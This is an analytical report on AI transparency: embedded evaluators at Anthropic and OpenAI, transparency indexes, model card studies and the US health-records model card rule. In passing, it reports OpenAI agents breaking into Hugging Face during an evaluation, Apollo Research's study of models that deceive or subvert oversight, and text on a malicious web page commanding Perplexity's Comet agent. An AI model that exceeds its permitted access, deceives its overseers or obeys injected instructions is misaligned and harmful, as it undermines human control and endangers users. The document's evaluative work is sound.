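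METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists non-public evidence behind its conclusions, including five passages redacted in the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. That is much more than an ordinary reader gets, but Anthropic supplied all of it, and a reviewer who only receives answers may not know what else to ask.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a nearly finished model misses much of the danger. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive the people overseeing them, cites a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. The problem arose well before the final version of a model existed, so testing that version could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on the company's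 procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and a tester with access only to the model can't inspect those procedures. Apollo Research was preparing to do embedded evaluations itself, so it had a stake in the conclusion, but the July incident supports it.

### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Both companies also signed up to a White House accord to work with external evaluators. What the evaluators could publish was contentious from the start. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over it because they feared findings would reveal trade secrets.

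Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff have Anthropic equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stressed, but it can require them to redact certain sensitive information. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, though on narrower terms.

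OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations, each with an agreed scope: METR, Apollo Research, the research group Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert OpenAI's control over them or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site checking how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception.

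| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | On site, within a scope agreed for each project |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | The assessors publish, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove certain sensitive information | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
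| Openness about limits | METR can disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether its findings depended on it | Apollo Research can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners when nobody had forced it to, and hoped that the pilot would lead to something broader, but insisted that it didn't meet the pledge. The narrow scope means that Transluce can examine one set of tests thoroughly in six weeks, and that readers will know what it examined. However, an assessor with such a limited scope may never see a problem in another department.

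Payment is a further difficulty. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work and has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's October criteria for independence require that evaluators own no equity in the company and don't depend on it financially. Accenture earns most of its income elsewhere, but its planned investment gives it a reason to keep Anthropic, the new business's first large customer, happy.

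By comparison, METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. That is a lot for a nonprofit, but less than a fifth of what Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend in an average year. Evaluators that developers pay could therefore soon do most of the evaluations. OpenAI's protocols have sections on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods, which usually restrict moves between an assessor and the company it assessed.

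### Do independent assessments make the documents credible?

The best evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that AI was making Anthropic's research about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to three times. A few days later, Anthropic released the 5.2 card and judged in it that the model had not crossed its threshold for this kind of risk. Mowshowitz used METR's estimate to argue that this judgement was wrong. Readers of earlier cards rarely had an outside figure to compare with the company's own judgement.

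The same assessment shows that a developer can keep considerable control without a veto. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, disclose that there were redactions, and include a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that much of the support is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different estimate.

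Companies have security reasons for caution as well as competitive ones. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with an employee's access would be a more attractive target, and some information about dangerous abilities should stay secret. These concerns justify redacting technical details, but they are a weaker reason for redacting an embarrassing finding, so it matters that evaluators can tell the public what kind of information the company removed.

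SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, rejects the arrangement. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), published before METR's team began work at Anthropic, he argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could take away any power it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

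METR's openness about these ties partly addresses the problem, because readers can take them into account. Using several assessors also helps, since Apollo Research or Transluce could notice something that METR missed or was reluctant to criticise. But few people have the necessary expertise, and strict rules about friendships and past jobs could exclude many of the best. Even an independent evaluator can run a poor test. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports questions about the state of the science as well as the field's independence. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, has similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

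Gyges's point about power is harder to answer. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal authority. If METR published something damaging, Anthropic could decline to renew its access. Anthropic probably wouldn't do this over a minor criticism, because outsiders would notice and it would look as if it had something to hide. It might do it over a serious one, when the public would most need the evaluators. Pooled funding wouldn't solve this, because an evaluator with secure funding can still lose access.

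## What do the documents leave out?

Outside assessors mostly examine material that a developer has published or agreed to show them. Other researchers look for what is missing by listing facts that ought to be public and counting how many have been published. They have done this for the largest developers, for AI agents, and for tens of thousands of ordinary model cards.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

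*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. "Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model. Of the 100 indicators, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself and its tests; and 36 cover its use after release.

A company gets the point for the "train-test overlap" indicator if it measures how much of the test material was in the model's training data and publishes the result. None of the 13 companies did, although 12 published benchmark results.

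Two researchers independently scored each company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Seven companies had filled in their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers searched public sources with help from an AI agent. All 13 companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

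The final average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. Anthropic (46), Google (41) and OpenAI (35) were in the middle. These are some of the averages by topic:

| Topic | Average score | Example of what the indicators ask |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | How much data was there, and in which languages? |
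| Usage | 25% | How much do people use the model, and for what? |
| Computing power | 26% | How much energy did the training take? |
| Impact | 29% | Which products and organisations use the model? |
| Risks | 32% | Did the company test for risks before release and publish the results? |
| Capabilities | 40% | Which abilities did the company train the model to have? |
| Safeguards for those who build on the model | 75% | What protection against attacks does the company offer or recommend? |

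The low score on risks is probably the most serious for a deployer. Only four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest that the reason is commercial, because good benchmark scores help sell a model while published risks could invite lawsuits.

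### Did companies become more secretive?

The average fell by 17 points in a year, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. The two averages are not directly comparable, so the fall does not necessarily mean that openness declined sharply.

First, most of the 17-point fall comes from the change in which companies were scored. The nine companies in both editions fell by an average of only five or six points. Of these, IBM gained 31 points and Writer 16, while the other seven lost points, with the largest falls at Mistral (37) and Meta (29). Five others left the index, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged about 22 points.

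The indicators changed too. Only nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the rest from old ones. Many became stricter. Previously a company could get a point for describing its model's capabilities in general terms, such as "text generation". Now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. A company could therefore publish the same information in both years and get a lower score.

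The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's official summary. This affects the scores because companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those that didn't. Some of that gap comes from information that outsiders couldn't have found, and some may exist because secretive companies are less likely to take part.

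Some companies clearly disclosed less than before, but the index doesn't show that the industry became 17 points less open. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power in 2024 but named no supplier in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. For its 2024 score, OpenAI could cite the GPT-4 system card, which describes how the company detects misuse and warns, suspends or bans users. Wan and colleagues found much less about enforcement in the card for o3, the model they scored in 2025.

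### Agents without cards of their own

The index scores companies on their main models, but many people now use those models through agents, which another company may have built. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of 31 December 2025. Seven specialists each covered particular topics, using only public material and without testing the agents. At least one other person reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of them gave substantive comments.

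The researchers found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 entries, or 17%. Of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact, 135 were empty, or 56%. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing. Nine developers published capability benchmarks. Only four agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

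Nearly all the agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers publish long cards. But as with the phone company's agent, a model's test results may not apply to an agent built on it, because the developer tested the model without that agent's tools, memory and permissions.

Suppose two shopping agents use the same model, which chooses the wrong product in 1% of purchases. One agent asks the user to approve each order, and users notice 80% of the mistakes, so it buys the wrong product in 0.2% of cases. The other agent pays without asking, so it buys the wrong product in 1% of cases. The model card would be the same for both agents, even though the second buys the wrong product five times as often.

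Among the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, ChatGPT Agent needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, while Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carries on by itself once it has started. In 2025 security researchers found that text on a malicious web page could give Comet commands. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluations specific to Comet and no third-party testing. Users couldn't have learned from a model card for the underlying model which websites, accounts and actions Comet would combine.

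Sometimes nobody can write a complete card. HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses set up their own agents, but HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the underlying model. HubSpot could still publish tests of typical set-ups.

An empty entry in the index doesn't prove nobody ran a test. Staufer and colleagues recorded "none found" when they saw no public information and "none" only when they could confirm something didn't exist. They may also have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. The index is nearly a year old, so some of these agents may have cards by now. A company considering one of them should look for a card first and then ask the developer for test results.

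### What 32,111 model cards contained

Most AI models come from small teams or individuals who share them on platforms such as Hugging Face. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined all 74,970 models on the platform in October 2022. Fewer than half had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which of the usual sections each of the 32,111 cards contained:

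| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Five model cards in six had no section on how well the model worked, though reporting this was one of the main purposes of the original proposal. A keyword search may miss a limitation that a developer mentions under an unusual heading, but probably not often enough to explain such low figures.

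Tools that built the model and automatically filled in part of its model card produced about 85% of the sections on environmental impact. Developers seem to document more when it takes no effort. Software can record energy use, but it can't easily identify which people a model will fail for.

The researchers also tested whether better cards attract users. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models that got no new card. They did this in two batches:

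- In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, compared with 2.4% for the models without new cards.
- In the second, of 16 models, downloads rose by 29% (with a 95% confidence interval of 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group didn't change significantly.

With one positive result out of two and only 42 models, the experiment is weak evidence that cards increase downloads. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and it should have affected the comparison models as well. The experiment also doesn't show whether the people who downloaded a model chose a more suitable one or used it more safely.

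### A cheaper score with a different answer

*AI Transparency Atlas*, a newer attempt to measure completeness from December 2025, automates nearly all of the work. Software searches the web for information about a model, and three language models then label each item "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent" by majority vote. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3, whereas the Stanford team took a year to assess 13 companies.

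The scores are weighted towards safety, with 45% of the total for safety evaluations and critical risks. The largest gaps were in tests for deception (148 points lost), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each was worth four points per model, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 points on each.

The researchers also read 100 Hugging Face cards and found performance measures in more than 90% of them, a far higher share than Liang and colleagues had found. This may reflect some progress since 2022, but the sample was much smaller and the method was different. The information can still be hard to find, because the section on how to use a model appeared under 97 different names across the documents they studied.

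xAI scores about 80% on this measure, though it got only 14 out of 100 in the Stanford index. The two teams looked at different versions of its Grok model, but they also valued different things. xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrates on refusals, resistance to attacks and dangerous uses, which earn many points in the Atlas. The Stanford index gives a third of its points to data, computing power and other inputs, and xAI had disclosed almost nothing about those for Grok 3. A company that wants to know whether Grok resists jailbreaks may find the Atlas score more relevant, while a publisher wondering if xAI trained on its books would learn more from the Stanford one.

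The automated labels also need checking. When Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to help with their search, it often found relevant facts that people had missed, but it also returned material that only looked relevant, and they needed experts to tell the difference. If a language model labeled a vague promise about child safety as a test result, the developer would get credit for a test that may not exist.

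### Late, short and missing cards

Annual indexes can't show whether a document was available when people started using a model. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it its most capable model so far, but published no model card with it. As Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Google had promised at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models, including their safety evaluations. It made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

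Google said on 2 April that the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was "forthcoming". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that a six-page card appeared about three weeks after the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager" and pointed out that it lacked key results, such as those from attempts to get dangerous answers out of the model. Google denied having broken its commitments and said a fuller report would follow once the model was no longer a "preview". *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers signed a letter in August accusing the company of violating the Seoul commitments.

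The "preview" label is a poor excuse for the delay, because it did not change whether the model could help someone do harm. Members of the public could already use the model, and Google was offering it widely to American college students.

OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, released that April. It said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", because OpenAI's reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. When CyberScoop asked about its policies, OpenAI pointed to a 2023 statement that it would prioritise safety testing for models more powerful than the industry's best. This is a reasonable way to decide which model to test first for help with biological weapons, but OpenAI was promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which it had tested, so the older results might not have applied. A business building a customer-service agent on GPT-4.1 would also have needed to know how often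 the model made things up or followed instructions in a malicious email, even if other models were more powerful.

Both companies now document a wider range of models. In July 2026 OpenAI published *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers two voice models. Google's list of model cards has 16 entries dated 2026 for Gemini models alone, including separate cards for audio and image versions. In 2025 Bankston worried that Google would stop publishing separate results for specialised versions, because it planned only one full safety report per model family. The separate cards partly address that concern, but a version can have its own card without its own full set of safety tests.

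Google's list gives only one date for each card, usually that of the latest update. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated 27 June 2025, so a reader couldn't tell that the model had been public since March or that its first card came out in April. Listing each model's release date and the date its card was first published would fix this, and a change log like the one in OpenAI's Astra card would also help.

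Length varies a lot too. Critics complained that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Gemini 2.5 Pro's first one, while Anthropic's 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 30 times as long. A six-page card is too short to cover everything a developer should report about a frontier model, but even a very long card can leave out an error rate that a customer needs.

### Are the reasons for withholding information good ones?

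Google gave the Stanford team more specific reasons for withholding information than most companies did. It argued that details about training data could help people plant harmful material in it, and that figures for computing power, combined with other facts about a model, could help bad actors work out how Google had built it. Both are possible, and the case for withholding details of tests on biological weapons is even stronger. But security is a weak reason to withhold how many people use a model or how often it gives wrong medical advice. Companies can also describe security measures without making them useless. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their models against theft, and Wan and colleagues think that disclosure at this level weakens security little, if at all.

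The Seoul commitments allow companies to withhold information when publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Companies should still share it with their home government, but outsiders can't easily check whether they do. When Nolan and Kahn asked whether Google had submitted Gemini 2.5 Pro to British or American government testers, Google didn't answer.

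Trade secrets, for which the law has its own exemptions, are a more common reason. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 of the 100 indicators, stating that the information was proprietary and that withholding it protected the company's competitive advantages. IBM got every point for data, computing power and other inputs, and published the estimated cost of its model as $10 million, including $4 million for processing data. A commercial company can therefore disclose such information, though IBM probably risks less by doing so, since rivals have less to gain from copying a small model than from copying one of the most capable in the world.

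This reason also explains some omissions better than others. A competitor could use a list of data sources or a training method to improve its own model. It could do little with the rate at which Claude wrongly refuses harmless requests, except cite it in an advertisement. That would embarrass Anthropic, but it wouldn't give away a trade secret. Wan and colleagues note that developers may also withhold details about training data because several of them are fighting copyright lawsuits, and a detailed list of sources could help the other side.

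Google also said that there was no standard method for reporting environmental impact. It could still publish an estimate and explain its method, as Meta did when it reported emissions of 1,999 tons for training Llama 4. Readers would know more than they do now, though they would have to be careful when comparing companies.

Lack of time is the least convincing reason for missing documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* describes how the necessary facts are scattered among engineers, safety teams and communications staff, and one company told the Stanford team that it was too busy to prepare a report. But most of the work on a frontier model's card is the testing, and writing up the results takes much less time. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. If so, it could have published at least a summary on the first day. If it hadn't finished the tests, as Bankston suspected,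 the problem was that it released the model too early. A developer in a hurry could reasonably publish a short card at launch and add to it later, as long as the short version includes the main results and lists the tests still to come.

### Disclosure is not safety

Even a perfect score on one of these indexes wouldn't mean that a model was safe. IBM earned its point for risk evaluation partly by publishing a score of 0.81 for avoiding leaks of personal information, where higher is better, and it would have earned the same point with 0.31. This rule makes sense for a transparency index, since companies would otherwise have a reason to hide bad results, but it means that a buyer has to read the test results as well as the index score.

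The Stanford index can even give a company a point for information it doesn't have. If a developer trained its model on rented computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it generally gets the point by saying so and naming the supplier that does know. Readers learn whom to ask, but the energy use remains unknown.

The scores also don't show whether a published figure is accurate or relevant. Epic could have earned a point on an index like these for publishing the AUC of its sepsis model, even though the model later missed most of the sepsis cases in Michigan.

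## Do users read the documents, and do they act differently?

A developer could publish every fact these indexes look for without changing how people use its system. The largest attempt to show model cards to working users was in American healthcare, where a federal rule required developers, from January 2025, to include them in the software that doctors and nurses use all day. The government finalised the removal of this requirement in October 2026, partly because clinicians rarely opened the cards. Experiments are a little more encouraging, because people asked to examine a system do use its documentation. However, extra information doesn't reliably help them catch the system's mistakes.

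### Model cards in American health records

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. According to MLO's *HHS finalizes rule to advance health IT interoperability and algorithm transparency*, certified software supports the care given by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

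ONC's HTI-1 rule required this software to show "source attributes" for any predictive tool that came with it, such as a sepsis alert. Each attribute is a fact about the tool, and the rule listed 31 of them. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post about the rule's reversal, describes what they covered:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is for
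- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- how the developer would maintain and monitor it

C&M Health Law's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024) explains that the regulations were meant to let users judge whether a tool was acceptably fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. They also required developers to manage the tools' risks.

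According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the duty fell on the developer of the health-record software and covered only tools supplied as part of it. Epic would have had to supply the attributes for its own sepsis model, but a hospital that bought a separate alert from a start-up would have had to ask the start-up for them. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide for academic medical centres, however, advised that a hospital running its own predictive model inside certified software was effectively a developer and had to be able to provide all 31 attributes itself.

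The attributes were for the software's users, not for patients. HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023) lists the ways a developer could present them in plain language, which were directly on the screen, on a further screen, or through a link. A developer could therefore comply by putting the attributes on a separate page that nurses had no reason to open.

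### The reversal

In December 2025, ONC proposed the HTI-5 rule, which would remove 34 of the 60 certification criteria, revise seven, and "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to its fact sheet *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

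The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. It removes only 14 criteria, as Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reported, so ONC backed down on 20 of the removals it had proposed. It did not back down on model cards. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, identifies three duties that developers lose:

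- building and maintaining screens that show the source attributes of predictive tools
- regularly reviewing and updating the attributes and their own risk management practices
- managing the risks of predictive tools as a condition of certification

The change takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three technical instructions that take effect on 1 January 2027. Those dates come from GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, the official review of the rule's procedure.

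A large majority of the public comments opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams, more than the clinicians who saw the alerts, were the cards' real readers. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency but gave three reasons for going ahead: that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

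Clinicians probably rarely opened the cards, but this is weak evidence that the cards were useless. A card describes the tool rather than the patient, so its content doesn't change from one alert to the next. A nurse who has read it once has little reason to open it again, especially when a patient is getting worse. The information matters more when a hospital is choosing a tool, setting its threshold or deciding which wards should have it. Digital Health Insights describes the original purpose as helping healthcare providers understand a tool before they put it to use. ONC could have dropped the bedside screens and kept the document for buyers.

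ONC was right that the benefits were unproven, but developers had been under the requirement for less than a year when ONC proposed to end it, so there had been little time to measure any benefits.

The cost argument has some force, though the $1.55 billion saving is for the whole rule, not just the model cards. Pennic gives the annual equivalent as $108.1 million, which goes to developers. Some of the work will move to their customers, because each hospital now has to ask separately for facts that a developer could have written once for everybody. As an invented example, if 3,000 hospitals each spent 200 hours a year on this at $100 an hour, they would spend $60 million, which would offset much of what developers save.

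ONC's argument about other regulators is the weakest. Nonalgorithmic points out that many of the tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which leaves only the rule against discrimination. That rule wouldn't help with an alert that misses two-thirds of sepsis cases among all kinds of patients.

The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health-record software, welcomed the final rule in general terms. It was pleased that ONC had adopted several of its recommendations, but its statement doesn't mention model cards. Olsen (2026) reported in June, in *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*, that healthcare organisations had been asking the government for more help with governance and with evaluating AI tools. Removing a standard set of facts about each tool makes that evaluation harder.

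Some developers may keep producing cards anyway. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* predicted that contracts, market demand and other regulations would lead developers to keep meeting some of the dropped requirements. That seems likely for a large hospital group, whose business a vendor needs, but a rural hospital with 25 beds has much less bargaining power.

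### Do people notice more when they have a document?

The best evidence that documentation changes what people notice comes from a small experiment that Karen Boyd (2021) reported in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it for a task. Eleven of them also had a datasheet. They referred to it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other 12.

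The datasheet did well, but the conditions were favourable. The participants were specialists, they knew a researcher was listening, and they had nothing else to do. A recruiter who has to review 300 CVs in one afternoon has none of these advantages.

Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) studied less expert readers in *Interactive Model Cards*. Their interactive card let readers explore a model's results and try the model themselves. They interviewed 30 people, first experts in machine learning and AI ethics and then analysts who used such models at work, and showed them versions of this card and of an ordinary one. Interactivity and simpler design choices, such as plain wording, visual cues and warnings, helped the analysts find their way around the model and question it.

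Interviews can show that readers understand a card better, but not that they would choose a better model or catch more errors, and Crisan and colleagues didn't measure either outcome. The Hugging Face experiment described earlier measured behaviour only through downloads, and its results were mixed.

### Why documents fail their readers

Length is the most obvious problem. A clinician who spent ten seconds on each of the 31 source attributes would need more than five minutes, and a frontier model's system card can take hours to read. The usual remedy is a short summary with the details underneath. In *Presenting Machine Learning Model Information to Clinical End Users with Model Facts Labels* (2020), Sendak, Gao and colleagues proposed a one-page label for clinicians and filled one in for a sepsis model used at Duke University's hospital, including warnings about when not to use the model.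 They didn't test whether clinicians who had the label made better decisions.

Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016), in *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, tested simplified privacy notices, including one in the style of a warning label, on people who were about to answer very intimate questions. Simplification had little or no effect on what people understood or how much they revealed. The result may not fully apply to someone choosing software for a hospital, who has more reason to read carefully than someone filling in a survey, but it is a reason to test a summary before assuming that it works.

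Presenting statistics as counts of people is a better-tested remedy for jargon. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, asked 48 doctors to work out how likely a patient was to have a disease after a positive test. The doctors were right 10% of the time when the information came as probabilities, such as sensitivity and prevalence, and 46% of the time when the same information came as counts.

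Developers can report results as counts with almost no extra work. "Sensitivity 33%, specificity 83%, prevalence 6.6%" correctly describes the Epic sepsis model's results in Michigan, but few readers could turn it into something useful. A nurse can get the same information from "Of every 100 patients who trigger an alert, about 12 have sepsis." Doctors still got more than half of their answers wrong when given counts, though, so a card should state the conclusion as well as the numbers behind it.

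A document can also arrive too late to affect a purchase. Once a hospital has signed a contract, trained its staff and connected an alert to its records, it probably won't cancel because a card shows poor results for elderly patients. Hospitals can avoid this by asking for the document before buying. The guide for academic medical centres requires the source attributes on its intake checklist for clinical AI tools. According to the same guide, the federal requirement led several major centres to adopt the model card as their standard format. This is some of the clearest evidence that HTI-1 changed what hospitals did, and counting how often clinicians opened the cards would not capture it.

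Even a short, clear document published on time may not inform the decision someone is making. A card might say that a tool is less reliable for patients on dialysis, but a doctor needs to know this when treating one of those patients. Developers can put the warning in the product so that it appears only in those cases. Too many warnings, however, can lead people to ignore them. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), a literature review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably justified, but staff who dismiss alerts all day will sometimes dismiss an important one.

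A more forceful design makes users think before they see the system's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people making decisions about food with help from a simulated AI. Some had to make their own decision first, for example, or wait for the AI's suggestion. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply received the suggestion with an explanation. They also tended to dislike the designs that worked best, which is a problem for companies trying to sell such systems.

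### False reassurance

At worst, information about a system could lead people to trust it when it is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants could see exactly how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the result. Those who saw the calculation were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

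Clinicians have similar difficulties. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure from written cases. Some cases included an AI model's predictions, and some of the models were deliberately biased. One, for example, favoured a pneumonia diagnosis for patients aged 80 or older.

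| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73% without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with an explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with an explanation | −9.1 points |

The explanations were images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, so an attentive clinician could have noticed that it was relying on the wrong ones. Few seem to have noticed, since the small improvement with the biased model could easily have been due to chance.

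Both experiments are evidence against the assumption that more information about a system makes its users better at catching its errors, but neither tested a model card. An explanation of one prediction differs from a document about the whole system, and a card with the warning "this model over-diagnoses pneumonia in people over 80" might have helped more than an image.

A card normally states the model's accuracy. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach told participants a model's accuracy on test data, then let them see how it did on cases they were judging themselves. Both the stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed affected how much they trusted the model, and the observed accuracy could change the effect of the stated figure.

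This suggests that a hospital could counter false reassurance by running a new alert in the background for a month, with its output hidden from staff, and then showing them how often it was right about their own patients. If Epic's customers had done this, many would have learned that the model performed worse in their hospitals than in the developer's tests. It would also have taken time and required people who know how to analyse the results.

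### Readers who act for others

Most people affected by an AI system will never read its documents, but for many of them this doesn't matter much if someone competent reads the documents for them. Intermediaries can act on their behalf. A hospital's AI committee can refuse to buy a tool, a journalist can report that a card is missing, and an auditor can compare the developer's figures with new ones.

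Intermediaries have had visible effects. Epic changed its sepsis model after outside researchers and journalists criticised it, and reporters, not ordinary users, pressed Google about the missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An intermediary reads with a particular decision in mind and can spend a day on the document. The 31 source attributes were much better suited to such a reader than to a nurse.

Many US hospitals use predictive models without checking them for accuracy or bias. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey from 2023. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the developer of their health-record software. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had checked their accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked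 them for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins and those in a larger health system were more likely to do these checks.

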